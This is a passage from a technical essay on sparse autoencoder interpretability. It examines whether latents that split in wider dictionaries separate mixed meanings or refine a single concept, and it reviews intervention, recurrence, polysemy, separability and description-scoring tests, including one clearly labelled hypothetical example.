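This keeps the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so nothing else changes at that point in the network. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) also describes replacing a latent's activation with its average for the task. Another intervention it describes is steering, which adds or subtracts a small multiple of $d_i$ whether or not the latent is active.

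The effect of removing a latent means little unless it is compared with the effect of removing a similar one. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) selected latents in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B whose directions promoted a coherent set of tokens. They removed each one and measured the change in the logit, the model's raw score, for the token it promoted most. They did the same with a latent from the same layer that fired at the same position with an equally large contribution but promoted no coherent set. The selected latent had the larger effect in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer and model. Its median effect was 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the other latent.

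Comparing the descendants' effects is more informative than removing the parent on each descendant's inputs and checking whether the effects match. The parent adds the same direction wherever it fires, so its direct effect on the logits is similar in every context, even if it mixes unrelated meanings. To compare the descendants, one can remove the parent on descendant B's inputs, measure the drop in the predictions the parent supported, and then add descendant A's direction instead. If A and B are subcases of one concept, they share some effects, so adding A should reverse part of the drop. If the parent was mixed, A should do little better than a random direction of the same length. Adding B's own direction shows how much recovery is possible.

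The tested predictions have to include some that are general enough for the latents to share. The latents for "the" in algebra and in physics promote different nouns, so testing only "Lagrangian" would make them look unrelated. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that a latent can make a coherent causal contribution without always changing the logits in the same direction. A test of weekday latents should therefore include predictions that any day would support, as well as those specific to Tuesday.

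Zhang and colleagues measured such a general effect at layer 6 of Pythia-160M. They added a direction to the activation and recorded how much this changed the logit margin in favor of the correct parent category. The table shows the median change.

| Intervention | Change |
|---|---|
| Add the family direction | +0.0523 |
| Add a member's direction | +0.0523 |
| Add the family direction with its sign reversed | −0.0474 |
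| Add a random direction | −0.0003 |
| Remove the family direction | −0.0086 |

A member's direction favoured the category just as much as the family direction did. This shared effect is expected under refinement, but it doesn't show that the parent has a separate effect. Zhang and colleagues locate the effect in the family's subspace, the set of directions that its members span, rather than in one parent latent. We would need to test the shared part separately from what is specific to each member to learn whether it alone is responsible. The effects were also small, and they give no confidence intervals for them across families.

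Removing the family direction had a much weaker effect than adding it. *Many Are My Names* (2026) gives a general reason: when several latents carry the same information, removing one leaves the others in place. The model can also recover the information from other tokens. Adding a direction avoids both problems and shows that the direction can produce the effect, but not that the model normally relies on it.

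Steering a latent in both directions helps catch effects that a test in one direction would miss. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a latent in a toy model that pointed away from its matched concept. The first version of the test pushed it the wrong way, and the measured effect was exactly zero because the output stage cut off negative values. The paper also divides the drop in the intended output by the average change in all other outputs. A ratio near 1 means that the intervention did general damage and provides little evidence about the concept.

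Finding a distinction in the activations with a probe can't replace these interventions. Shi and colleagues describe a proof that suitable random one-layer networks make every pairwise combination of features readable. A probe could therefore find "Korean and HTTP" in a network that has never learned to use that combination.

### Does the grouping come back?

The recurrence test checks whether other SAEs also put the descendants' inputs under one latent. The researcher trains several SAEs at the parent's width with new seeds, and others at widths between the parent's and the larger dictionary's. If the parent represents a general concept, most runs should group these inputs again, possibly in smaller groups at the intermediate widths. An accidental mixture should change with the seed, so that Korean text shares a latent with HTTP requests in one run and with something else in the next.

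A grouping that reappears across training seeds isn't always a single concept. New seeds don't change which concepts occur together in the training text, so a hedged latent that mixes recipes with bulleted lists could reappear every time. Reappearance therefore mainly rules out chance, although a grouping that doesn't reappear is good evidence against a single concept.

Larger widths can better distinguish general concepts from mixtures if Peng and colleagues are right that general latents eventually return alongside their subcases, while mixtures disappear. Their widest SAE contained 114,762 parent–child pairs, including pairs that form a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. About 70 per cent of the directions in their 4,096-latent SAEs had a match at each of the five larger widths they tried.

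If a general latent disappears at a middle width and returns in a much larger dictionary, it is more likely to have represented a concept in its own right. If it never returns, the conclusion is weaker, because the largest dictionary may still be too small or its limit on active latents too strict. The prediction that such a latent will return also comes from a theory that assumes a fixed set of true concepts, which is itself disputed.

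### Weekdays and cookies

The weekday latent that Bussmann and Leask describe is a real example of refinement. In the wider SAE, they found seven latents that each fire on a single day and three that fire on several days. "A day of the week" describes all ten without naming separate topics, so the case passes the description test.

The parent latent's direction is close to the average of the single-day directions, which suggests that the single-day latents miss no large part of its meaning, though a mixture of unrelated meanings could produce the same result. The multi-day latents are better evidence because they show that even the larger dictionary still groups some of the days. Bussmann and Leask did not report a comparison with random groups, an intervention or a repeat with new seeds for this latent, so the argument that it split into finer subcases depends mostly on what its inputs mean.

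Levinson's examples come closer to mixed latents, but he found them by comparing two SAEs of equal width, so a larger dictionary didn't cause these splits. The "cookies" latent covered food and web technology. Another covered "flash" as a sudden, brief event and as the name of Adobe's software. The penalised SAE had a separate latent for each sense of both words. A third latent covered "let" in suggestions, in permissions and in phrases that introduce a new step. These are arguably subcases of one verb's use, so the method found both unrelated senses and what look like refinements.

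### Two parents with invented numbers

Suppose a small dictionary has one latent that fires on Korean text and HTTP requests, and another that fires on "penalty" and related words. In a wider dictionary, the first latent has a descendant for each topic. The second has descendants for penalties in football, law and statistics (where a penalty is a term added to a formula). In both cases, the descendants rebuild about 95 per cent of the parent's direction.

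The first parent's description is "Korean text", and the second's is "a punishment for breaking a rule". All the figures below are hypothetical.

| Measure | Korean and HTTP | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Description score for each descendant | Korean 96%, HTTP 51% | football 92%, law 97%, statistics 58% |
| Description score for the remainder | 55% | 70% |
| Average cosine between descendants | 0.03 | 0.32 |
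| Random groups at least as similar | 210 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| Cosine of each descendant with the average of the others | 0.03 | 0.40, 0.41, 0.37 |
| Lost prediction restored by another descendant | 2% | 6% |
| Lost prediction restored by a random direction | 1% | 1% |
| New seeds in which one latent covers all the descendants | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Wide dictionaries in which the general latent returns | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

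The first parent latent clearly mixes two unrelated topics, Korean and HTTP requests. Its description fails on HTTP requests, and its descendants are no more alike than a random pair ($p = 0.42$). The Korean direction has almost no effect on predictions about HTTP, and dictionaries trained with other seeds rarely group the two topics.

The results for "penalty" conflict. The descendants have similar directions, and other SAEs group them again. But the description poorly fits the word's use in statistics, and the football direction hardly helps with predictions in legal text. Counting how many tests favor each interpretation would be misleading, particularly since the similarity and direction tests aren't independent, because they use the same cosines.

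A different description, "the word 'penalty' or a close variant", might score above 95 per cent on all three descendants, which would resolve part of the conflict. The random groups may also have been too easy a baseline. If the researcher instead used 300 groups of latents that respond to one word in different senses, 72 of the groups might be at least as similar as the descendants, giving a p-value of 0.24. The shared direction would then be no larger than expected from a shared word.

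The output test should therefore include a task that depends on the word itself, such as spelling or repeating it. If the football direction restores, say, 80 per cent of the loss on that task in legal text, the parent represents one concept, the word "penalty", and the descendants are its senses. The same parent is mixed if it is interpreted as a latent for punishments, because it also fires on terms in statistical formulas.

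### Does "unrelated" depend on the chosen level of detail?

The "penalty" example raises the main objection to all of these tests, which is that any set of meanings falls under some broader concept. Korean text and HTTP requests are both text other than English prose, and baked cookies and browser cookies are both things called cookies. On this view, a mixed latent is only a general latent whose concept we haven't thought of or don't find natural. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* treats concept learning as aligning human concepts with the regions a model learns. How good that alignment is can depend on which concepts are listed.

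The broader concept should include the inputs on which the parent latent fires and exclude those on which it doesn't. Suppose that 20,000 tokens in a sample are not English prose, and that the parent fires on 1,000 of them, all Korean or HTTP. The concept "not English prose" includes every token on which the parent fires, but the parent fires on only 5 per cent of the concept's tokens. "Korean or HTTP" would meet both conditions, but only by listing the two topics, whereas "day of the week" meets both for the weekday latent without a list.

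This makes the objection much less serious, but it has limits. A general latent can miss many inputs because of absorption, so a low figure may reflect how the SAE divides inputs among its latents. A probe should check the missing inputs. Whether a description counts as a list also depends on the available vocabulary. For example, someone who maintains the server of a Korean website may have one name for logs that contain both Korean text and HTTP requests.

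A researcher can also test several levels of detail. *Signal in the Noise* (2025) groups SAE latents by the similarity of their written descriptions, because the latents vary in how specific they are. It uses four cutoffs, from 0.40 down to 0.15, to test whether the results depend on how different two meanings must be to count as distinct. For a split latent, one could report the level at which its descendants first fall into one group. Days of the week would join early, while Korean and HTTP would join only under a very broad heading. This method ranks splits by how closely related their meanings are, but it gives no natural cutoff between subcases and unrelated meanings, and it relies on human descriptions.

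The alternative is to use the model's own grouping: two meanings are related if the network treats them alike. The output test measures this, and it can find groups that people have no ready name for, such as base64 that encodes readable text. But the answer depends on which outputs the researcher measures. A network may treat "penalty" as one word when spelling it and as three senses when predicting the next sentence. The WordNet families that Zhang and colleagues used are human categories too. In their interventions, a member's direction had the same effect on the category as the family's direction, so the results didn't identify one level as the model's own.

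When the human and model groupings differ, which one to use depends on what the latent is for. Someone searching for documents about legal penalties needs a latent that matches the human concept, so activations on statistical formulas count as errors. Predicting what happens when the latent is switched off requires grouping inputs that the network processes similarly, even if those groups have no simple name.

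## Are latents in wider dictionaries less mixed?

If most splits separate mixed meanings, latents in a wider dictionary should on average be less mixed than those in a narrower one. If most splits are refinements, the descendants should cover narrower concepts but be no less mixed than their parents, which each already stood for one concept. The hedging degree falls as width increases, which gives the first prediction some support, though it measures only what new latents take from old ones. Researchers have also scored whole dictionaries using words with several meanings, labelled text, annotated images and written descriptions of latents.

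### Words with two meanings

The word "space" can mean the region beyond the atmosphere or a gap between two things. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) used such words to test whether SAEs separate meanings in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*. They took 1,112 sentence pairs from an existing dataset. Both sentences in a pair contain the same word, with the same sense in half of the pairs and different senses in the other half. For each sentence, they recorded which latent fired most strongly on the word. Ideally, the top latent would be the same for both sentences when the sense is the same, and different when it isn't.

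Let $r$ be the share of same-sense pairs with the same top latent (the recall), and $s$ the share of different-sense pairs with different top latents (the specificity). Because the two groups are the same size, the accuracy is $(r+s)/2$, and guessing gives 50 per cent. The table shows the accuracy of SAEs trained on two layers of GPT-2 small.

| Number of latents | 6,144 | 12,288 | 24,576 | 49,152 | 98,304 |
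|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | 60.1% | 63.3% | 65.9% | 66.7% | 65.8% |
| Layer 6 | 49.8% | 62.0% | 63.7% | 65.5% | 66.9% |

Accuracy rises with width and then levels off. The small drop at the end of the layer 4 series is about ten pairs, which could easily be chance. Layer 6 was still improving at the largest width.

Minegishi and colleagues also report that specificity rises with width up to a limit. This is weaker evidence, because specificity would rise even if latents split at random. For example, one published GPT-2 SAE that they tested had a recall of 94 per cent, a specificity of 38 per cent and an accuracy of 66 per cent. If a wider dictionary split each of its latents randomly into two equal parts, half of the pairs that had shared a top latent would no longer share one, whatever their senses. Recall would fall to 47 per cent, specificity would rise to 69 per cent, and accuracy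 would fall to 58 per cent. They also calculate the extreme case, an SAE that fires at random, which has a specificity of almost 100 per cent and an accuracy of 50 per cent.

The rise in accuracy is therefore the better evidence that wider dictionaries separate senses. It could understate the effect, because refinement lowers recall. If one latent for outer space splits into a latent for spacecraft and another for astronomy, two sentences about outer space may no longer share a top latent. Accuracy could level off because separations and refinements cancel out, or because few of the additional latents affect these words.

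The test has other weaknesses. The strongest latent on a word may represent something other than its sense, as Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge. They trained the SAEs on sentences from the same dataset as the test, and kept the sparsity coefficient fixed across widths, so L0 could change. One of their SAEs with 24,576 latents had an L0 of 531, more than ten times that of the GPT-2 SAEs that Leask and colleagues used. Published SAEs for two other models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, scored only 51 and 52 per cent, so the trend in GPT-2 may not extend to them. A latent for the word "space" itself would also fail on every different-sense pair, even though a word can be a single concept.

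### Overlap between topics at two widths

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared two published SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, one with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 116, and one with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 93. They ran both on five datasets with labelled categories: parts of speech, named entities, news topics, emotions, and types of encyclopedia entry.

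For each category, they found the 80 latents with the highest average activation. They measured overlap as the number of latents on every category's list divided by the number on at least one. For parts of speech, the overlap was about 38 per cent for the model's own neurons and 18 per cent for the narrower SAE. The wider SAE had less overlap than the narrower one on all five datasets.

A latent can appear in several lists and still fire much more strongly for one category than for the others. To capture such differences, Fereidouni and colleagues compared the full distributions of a latent's activations. Let $f_c$ be the distribution for category $c$, $\bar f$ the average of the $k$ distributions, and $H$ the entropy in bits, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The separability of a latent is

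$$S = \sqrt{\frac{H(\bar f) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_c H(f_c)}{\log_2 k}}$$

It is 0 if the latent's activations have the same distribution in every category and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. The table gives the average over all latents or neurons.

| Dataset | Model's own neurons | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
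| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

The wider SAE scores higher every time, by between 0.015 and 0.061. But splitting one concept into finer subcases could produce both this result and the lower overlap. Suppose the narrower SAE has a latent for people's names that fires on news about sport, politics and business. If the wider SAE replaces it with latents for athletes, politicians and executives, the topics share fewer latents and the average separability rises, even though the original latent stood for one concept. Both metrics measure how specific latents are to the chosen categories, and a latent for a single concept need not be specific to any of them.

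A latent can also score higher on separability because it fires rarely. Fereidouni and colleagues give the maximum score of 1 to any latent whose activations all come from one category. If a latent is unrelated to four equally common news topics and fires on $n$ articles in the sample, the probability that all of them share a topic is $(1/4)^{n-1}$. That is 0.4 per cent for five articles, 25 per cent for two and 100 per cent for one. If a broad latent split arbitrarily into latents that each fired on a single article, all of them would score 1. The wider SAE had four times as many latents and fewer active at once, so its average latent fired about a fifth as often. The average score doesn't show how much of the gain came from latents that fired very rarely.

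Fereidouni and colleagues also tested how precisely they could remove one category from the model's internal representation. Their method estimates the probability $p$ that an activation came from the target category and multiplies the activation by $1-p$, unless the activation lies far outside the category's usual range. They compared the loss of accuracy on the target category with the average loss on the others. Wider dictionaries consistently made the removal more selective. This shows a practical benefit, but the method changes many latents together, and dividing broad concepts into subcases would also help it target one category.

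### Matching latents to annotated images

With human annotations, researchers can check latents against a list of concepts chosen in advance. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* for SAEs trained on the outputs of image models, mainly CLIP, which links images with text. They used two photograph collections, CUB and COCO. CUB contains birds annotated with 312 attributes, such as bill colour or belly pattern, and COCO contains everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object. The SAEs had between 128 and 4,096 latents.

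For each attribute, the researchers looked for up to three latents that together fired on the right images. They scored the match with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of those firings that are correct) and recall (here, the share of the attribute's images on which at least one of the latents fires):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

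Even an untrained SAE matches more attributes when it has more latents, because the search covers more candidates. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtracted an untrained SAE's score from the trained SAE's score.

They also used an image generator to make copies of photographs with only one thing changed. In 2,933 pairs of bird images, the edit changed one attribute, for example by turning a plain breast into a spotted one. In 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes, it removed one kind of object. If the matched latents track the attribute or object, they should switch on when the edit adds it and off when the edit removes it.

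The table shows how both measures changed with width for SAEs trained on CLIP. BatchTopK SAEs apply the TopK limit across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate firing threshold for each latent.

| SAE type | Matching on birds | Response to edited birds | Response to edited scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | peaks at 512, then falls | similar to matching | falls at large widths |
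| Matryoshka | peaks at 256, then falls | similar to matching | peaks at 2,048, then levels off |
| TopK | peaks at 2,048 | peaks early, then falls sharply | falls at large widths |
| JumpReLU | dips at 256, then rises to 4,096 | roughly stable | falls only at 4,096 |

On the everyday scenes, matching did not peak early, and for BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs it stayed stable or kept improving at larger widths. Klotz and colleagues suggest that these more complex images need more latents. They conclude that moderate widths give the best balance between matching and response to edits.

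The match can be lower in a wider dictionary even if its latents are no more mixed. Suppose a narrow dictionary has one latent that perfectly matches "striped belly", and a wider one divides it into ten equally common subcases, each with a latent that fires on exactly the images in that subcase. The best single latent then has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.1, which gives an F1 score of 0.18. The best three together reach 0.46, down from 1 in the narrow dictionary. The limit of three latents matters in practice. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 in one TopK SAE, half of the bird attributes used more than five.

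The JumpReLU results on birds look like this kind of division. The score for the best single latent fell slowly as the dictionary widened, while the score for three latents rose from a width of 512 latents onwards. We would expect this pattern if wider dictionaries spread an attribute over several latents, though the scores don't show whether any particular latent split.

Refinement explains the TopK results on birds less well, because matching improved up to 2,048 latents but the response to edits had already fallen sharply by then. Some matched latents may have represented a species instead of an attribute. A latent for cardinals would match "red breast" well in ordinary photographs, but it might stay active after an edit that changed only the breast. Such a latent could represent a single concept and still fail the test, because that concept isn't the one on the list.

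These results are consistent with the gains that wider SAEs made on text. The largest image SAE was smaller than the smallest text SAE in the word test. The matching score also measures only how well the best latents for each human concept match it, so a dictionary could match all 312 attributes even if most of its other latents were mixed.

### When a description misses half of a latent

Another common method scores latents without a list of concepts. A language model describes a latent from examples on which it fires, and a model then uses the description to predict when the latent fires on new text. A high score may suggest that the latent stands for one concept, but the prediction task can be too easy.

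*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a latent that fires only on mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01 per cent of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has about a 90 per cent chance of containing neither. The description "mentions of Socrates" would then score perfectly despite omitting Los Angeles, because the correct prediction for every token would be that the latent doesn't fire.

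Their alternative compares examples at different levels of activation. A language model writes a description of at most 15 words from the 20 passages on which the latent fired most strongly, without seeing the activation values. Each test question then uses three other passages, one from the top of the remaining range, one from slightly lower down and one from the bottom, and the model has to rank them by activation. Guessing gives the exact order one time in six. If the top passage is about Los Angeles, the description "mentions of Socrates" will probably lead to a wrong answer.

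Zhang and Wang call the method dominance-aware because they sample latents according to how much each contributes to the SAE's total activation. On input $x$, the dominance of latent $i$ is

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{f_i(x)}{\sum_j f_j(x)}$$

They average this over inputs, divide the latents into four equal groups, and sample the same number from each. A simple average over the dictionary would weight a latent that rarely fires the same as one that contributes to most reconstructions. In the median SAE, the ten latents that fired most often supplied 7.8 per cent of the activation on an input, although the dictionaries had thousands of latents.

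Across more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter of latents had an average accuracy of 61.8 per cent, compared with 64.1 per cent for the rest. The difference is small, and about a third of the SAEs didn't show it. It was largest in BatchTopK and TopK SAEs, at 5.9 and 5.1 percentage points, and absent in JumpReLU SAEs and in Gated SAEs, a type that computes separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. A dominant latent could also score lower because a broad concept is hard to describe in 15 words. But Zhang and Wang found a similar weakness in SAEs trained on synthetic data with known concepts. In 71 of these 105 SAEs, the dominant latents matched a single concept significantly less clearly than the others.

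The new score still isn't a count of concepts. The description "Mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles" names two, yet it is well under 15 words and would accurately predict when the example latent fires. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that good predictions don't show how many concepts a latent represents.

They also report some results by width, using a standard description score for published SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Among SAEs with about 4,000 latents, those that best preserved the model's predictions tended to have the lowest description scores, with a rank correlation of −0.88. The correlation was weaker at larger widths, and was −0.66 across widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 together. This fits the idea that a narrow dictionary has to mix concepts to reconstruct activations well. However, SAEs of the same width differed in L0, which affects both reconstruction and how easily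 a latent can be described. The correlation also doesn't show whether descriptions were better in wider dictionaries.

### Dominant latents with close neighbours

Zhang and Wang found that dominant latents were also more redundant. They counted two latents as redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter were redundant with 1.64 times as many other latents as the average active latent was.

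Refinement may explain some of this redundancy, since subcases of one concept often share part of their direction. For example, in a TopK SAE with about 65,000 latents for Pythia-160M, latent 41902 fires on "the", while latent 46571 fires on possessives such as "their" and "whose". Their decoder directions have a cosine of 0.74, but they fired together only 7 times in a sample where one fired 316 times and the other 57. Zhang and Wang added each direction to the model's activations at positions where neither latent was active. Both directions raised the score of the same chosen token by similar amounts, 0.56 and 0.61 on average.

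They call this pattern feature sharding and treat it as a failure, because two latents write nearly the same thing in different contexts. The pair could equally be subcases of "determiner", the grammatical class that includes articles and possessives. Because the example comes from a single dictionary, it doesn't show whether a narrower SAE had one latent for both. Still, a wide dictionary can score worse on redundancy because it has divided a broad concept into subcases, so greater redundancy doesn't mean that splits failed to separate meanings.

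### Why averages cannot show what happened to one parent

A wider dictionary can have a higher average purity even if the latents related to those in the narrower dictionary are no purer. In the GPT-2 comparison by Leask and colleagues, 657 of the wider dictionary's 1,536 latents were novel, and the other 879 were related to latents in the narrower dictionary. Suppose the narrower dictionary's average purity is 0.60 on some scale. If the related latents also average 0.60 and the novel ones average 0.80, the wider dictionary scores 0.69. If the related latents improve to 0.75 but the novel ones average only 0.35, the wider dictionary scores 0.58, which is lower than the narrower one even though the related latents are purer.

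Refinement can also raise the average without any novel latents. If a dictionary has one mixed latent and one latent for a single concept, half of its latents are pure. If the pure latent then splits into nine subcases while the mixed one still fires on all the same inputs, 90 per cent of the latents are pure, even though the larger dictionary hasn't separated any mixed meanings.

Averaged scores may not measure what training has achieved. Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations, using the averages of two monosemanticity scores that were not designed to rate a whole dictionary. The first score is based on how similar the images that most strongly activate a latent are, and its average barely differed among the three on photographs of birds or of everyday scenes. The second uses a trained classifier to relate latents to attributes, and its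 average failed to distinguish the three on birds but did better on everyday scenes.

None of the comparisons in these four studies follows a parent latent into a wider dictionary, so they can't tell us what proportion of splits separated mixed meanings. A direct test would compare each parent with its own descendants on the same tokens. Suppose the descendants divide the parent's $n$ tokens between them without overlap, and descendant $k$ fires on $n_k$ of these. Let $q$ be the share of a latent's tokens that belong to its most common concept. The gain in purity is

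$$G = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,q_k - q_{\text{parent}}$$

For example, a parent that fires on 600 tokens of Korean text and 400 tokens of HTTP requests has a purity of 0.60. If one descendant fires on 580 of the Korean tokens and 20 of the HTTP tokens, and the other fires on the rest, their weighted purity is 0.96, a gain of 0.36.

The test needs a control in which the tokens are reassigned at random among descendants of the same sizes. With two large descendants, random assignment leaves the purity close to 0.60. But if the parent's tokens were divided at random among 500 latents, two to each, the expected purity would be about 0.76, because about half of the pairs would contain only one concept and the others would be evenly mixed. A gain in purity shows that a split separated the two meanings only if it is well above the gain from random assignment.

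A study could repeat this for a random sample of parents and count how many splits separated mixed meanings, but it would need to fix the list of concepts beforehand because the count depends on that list. For example, splitting the weekday latent into single days gains nothing if the list has "day of the week" as one concept, but gains 0.86 if it has seven equally common days.
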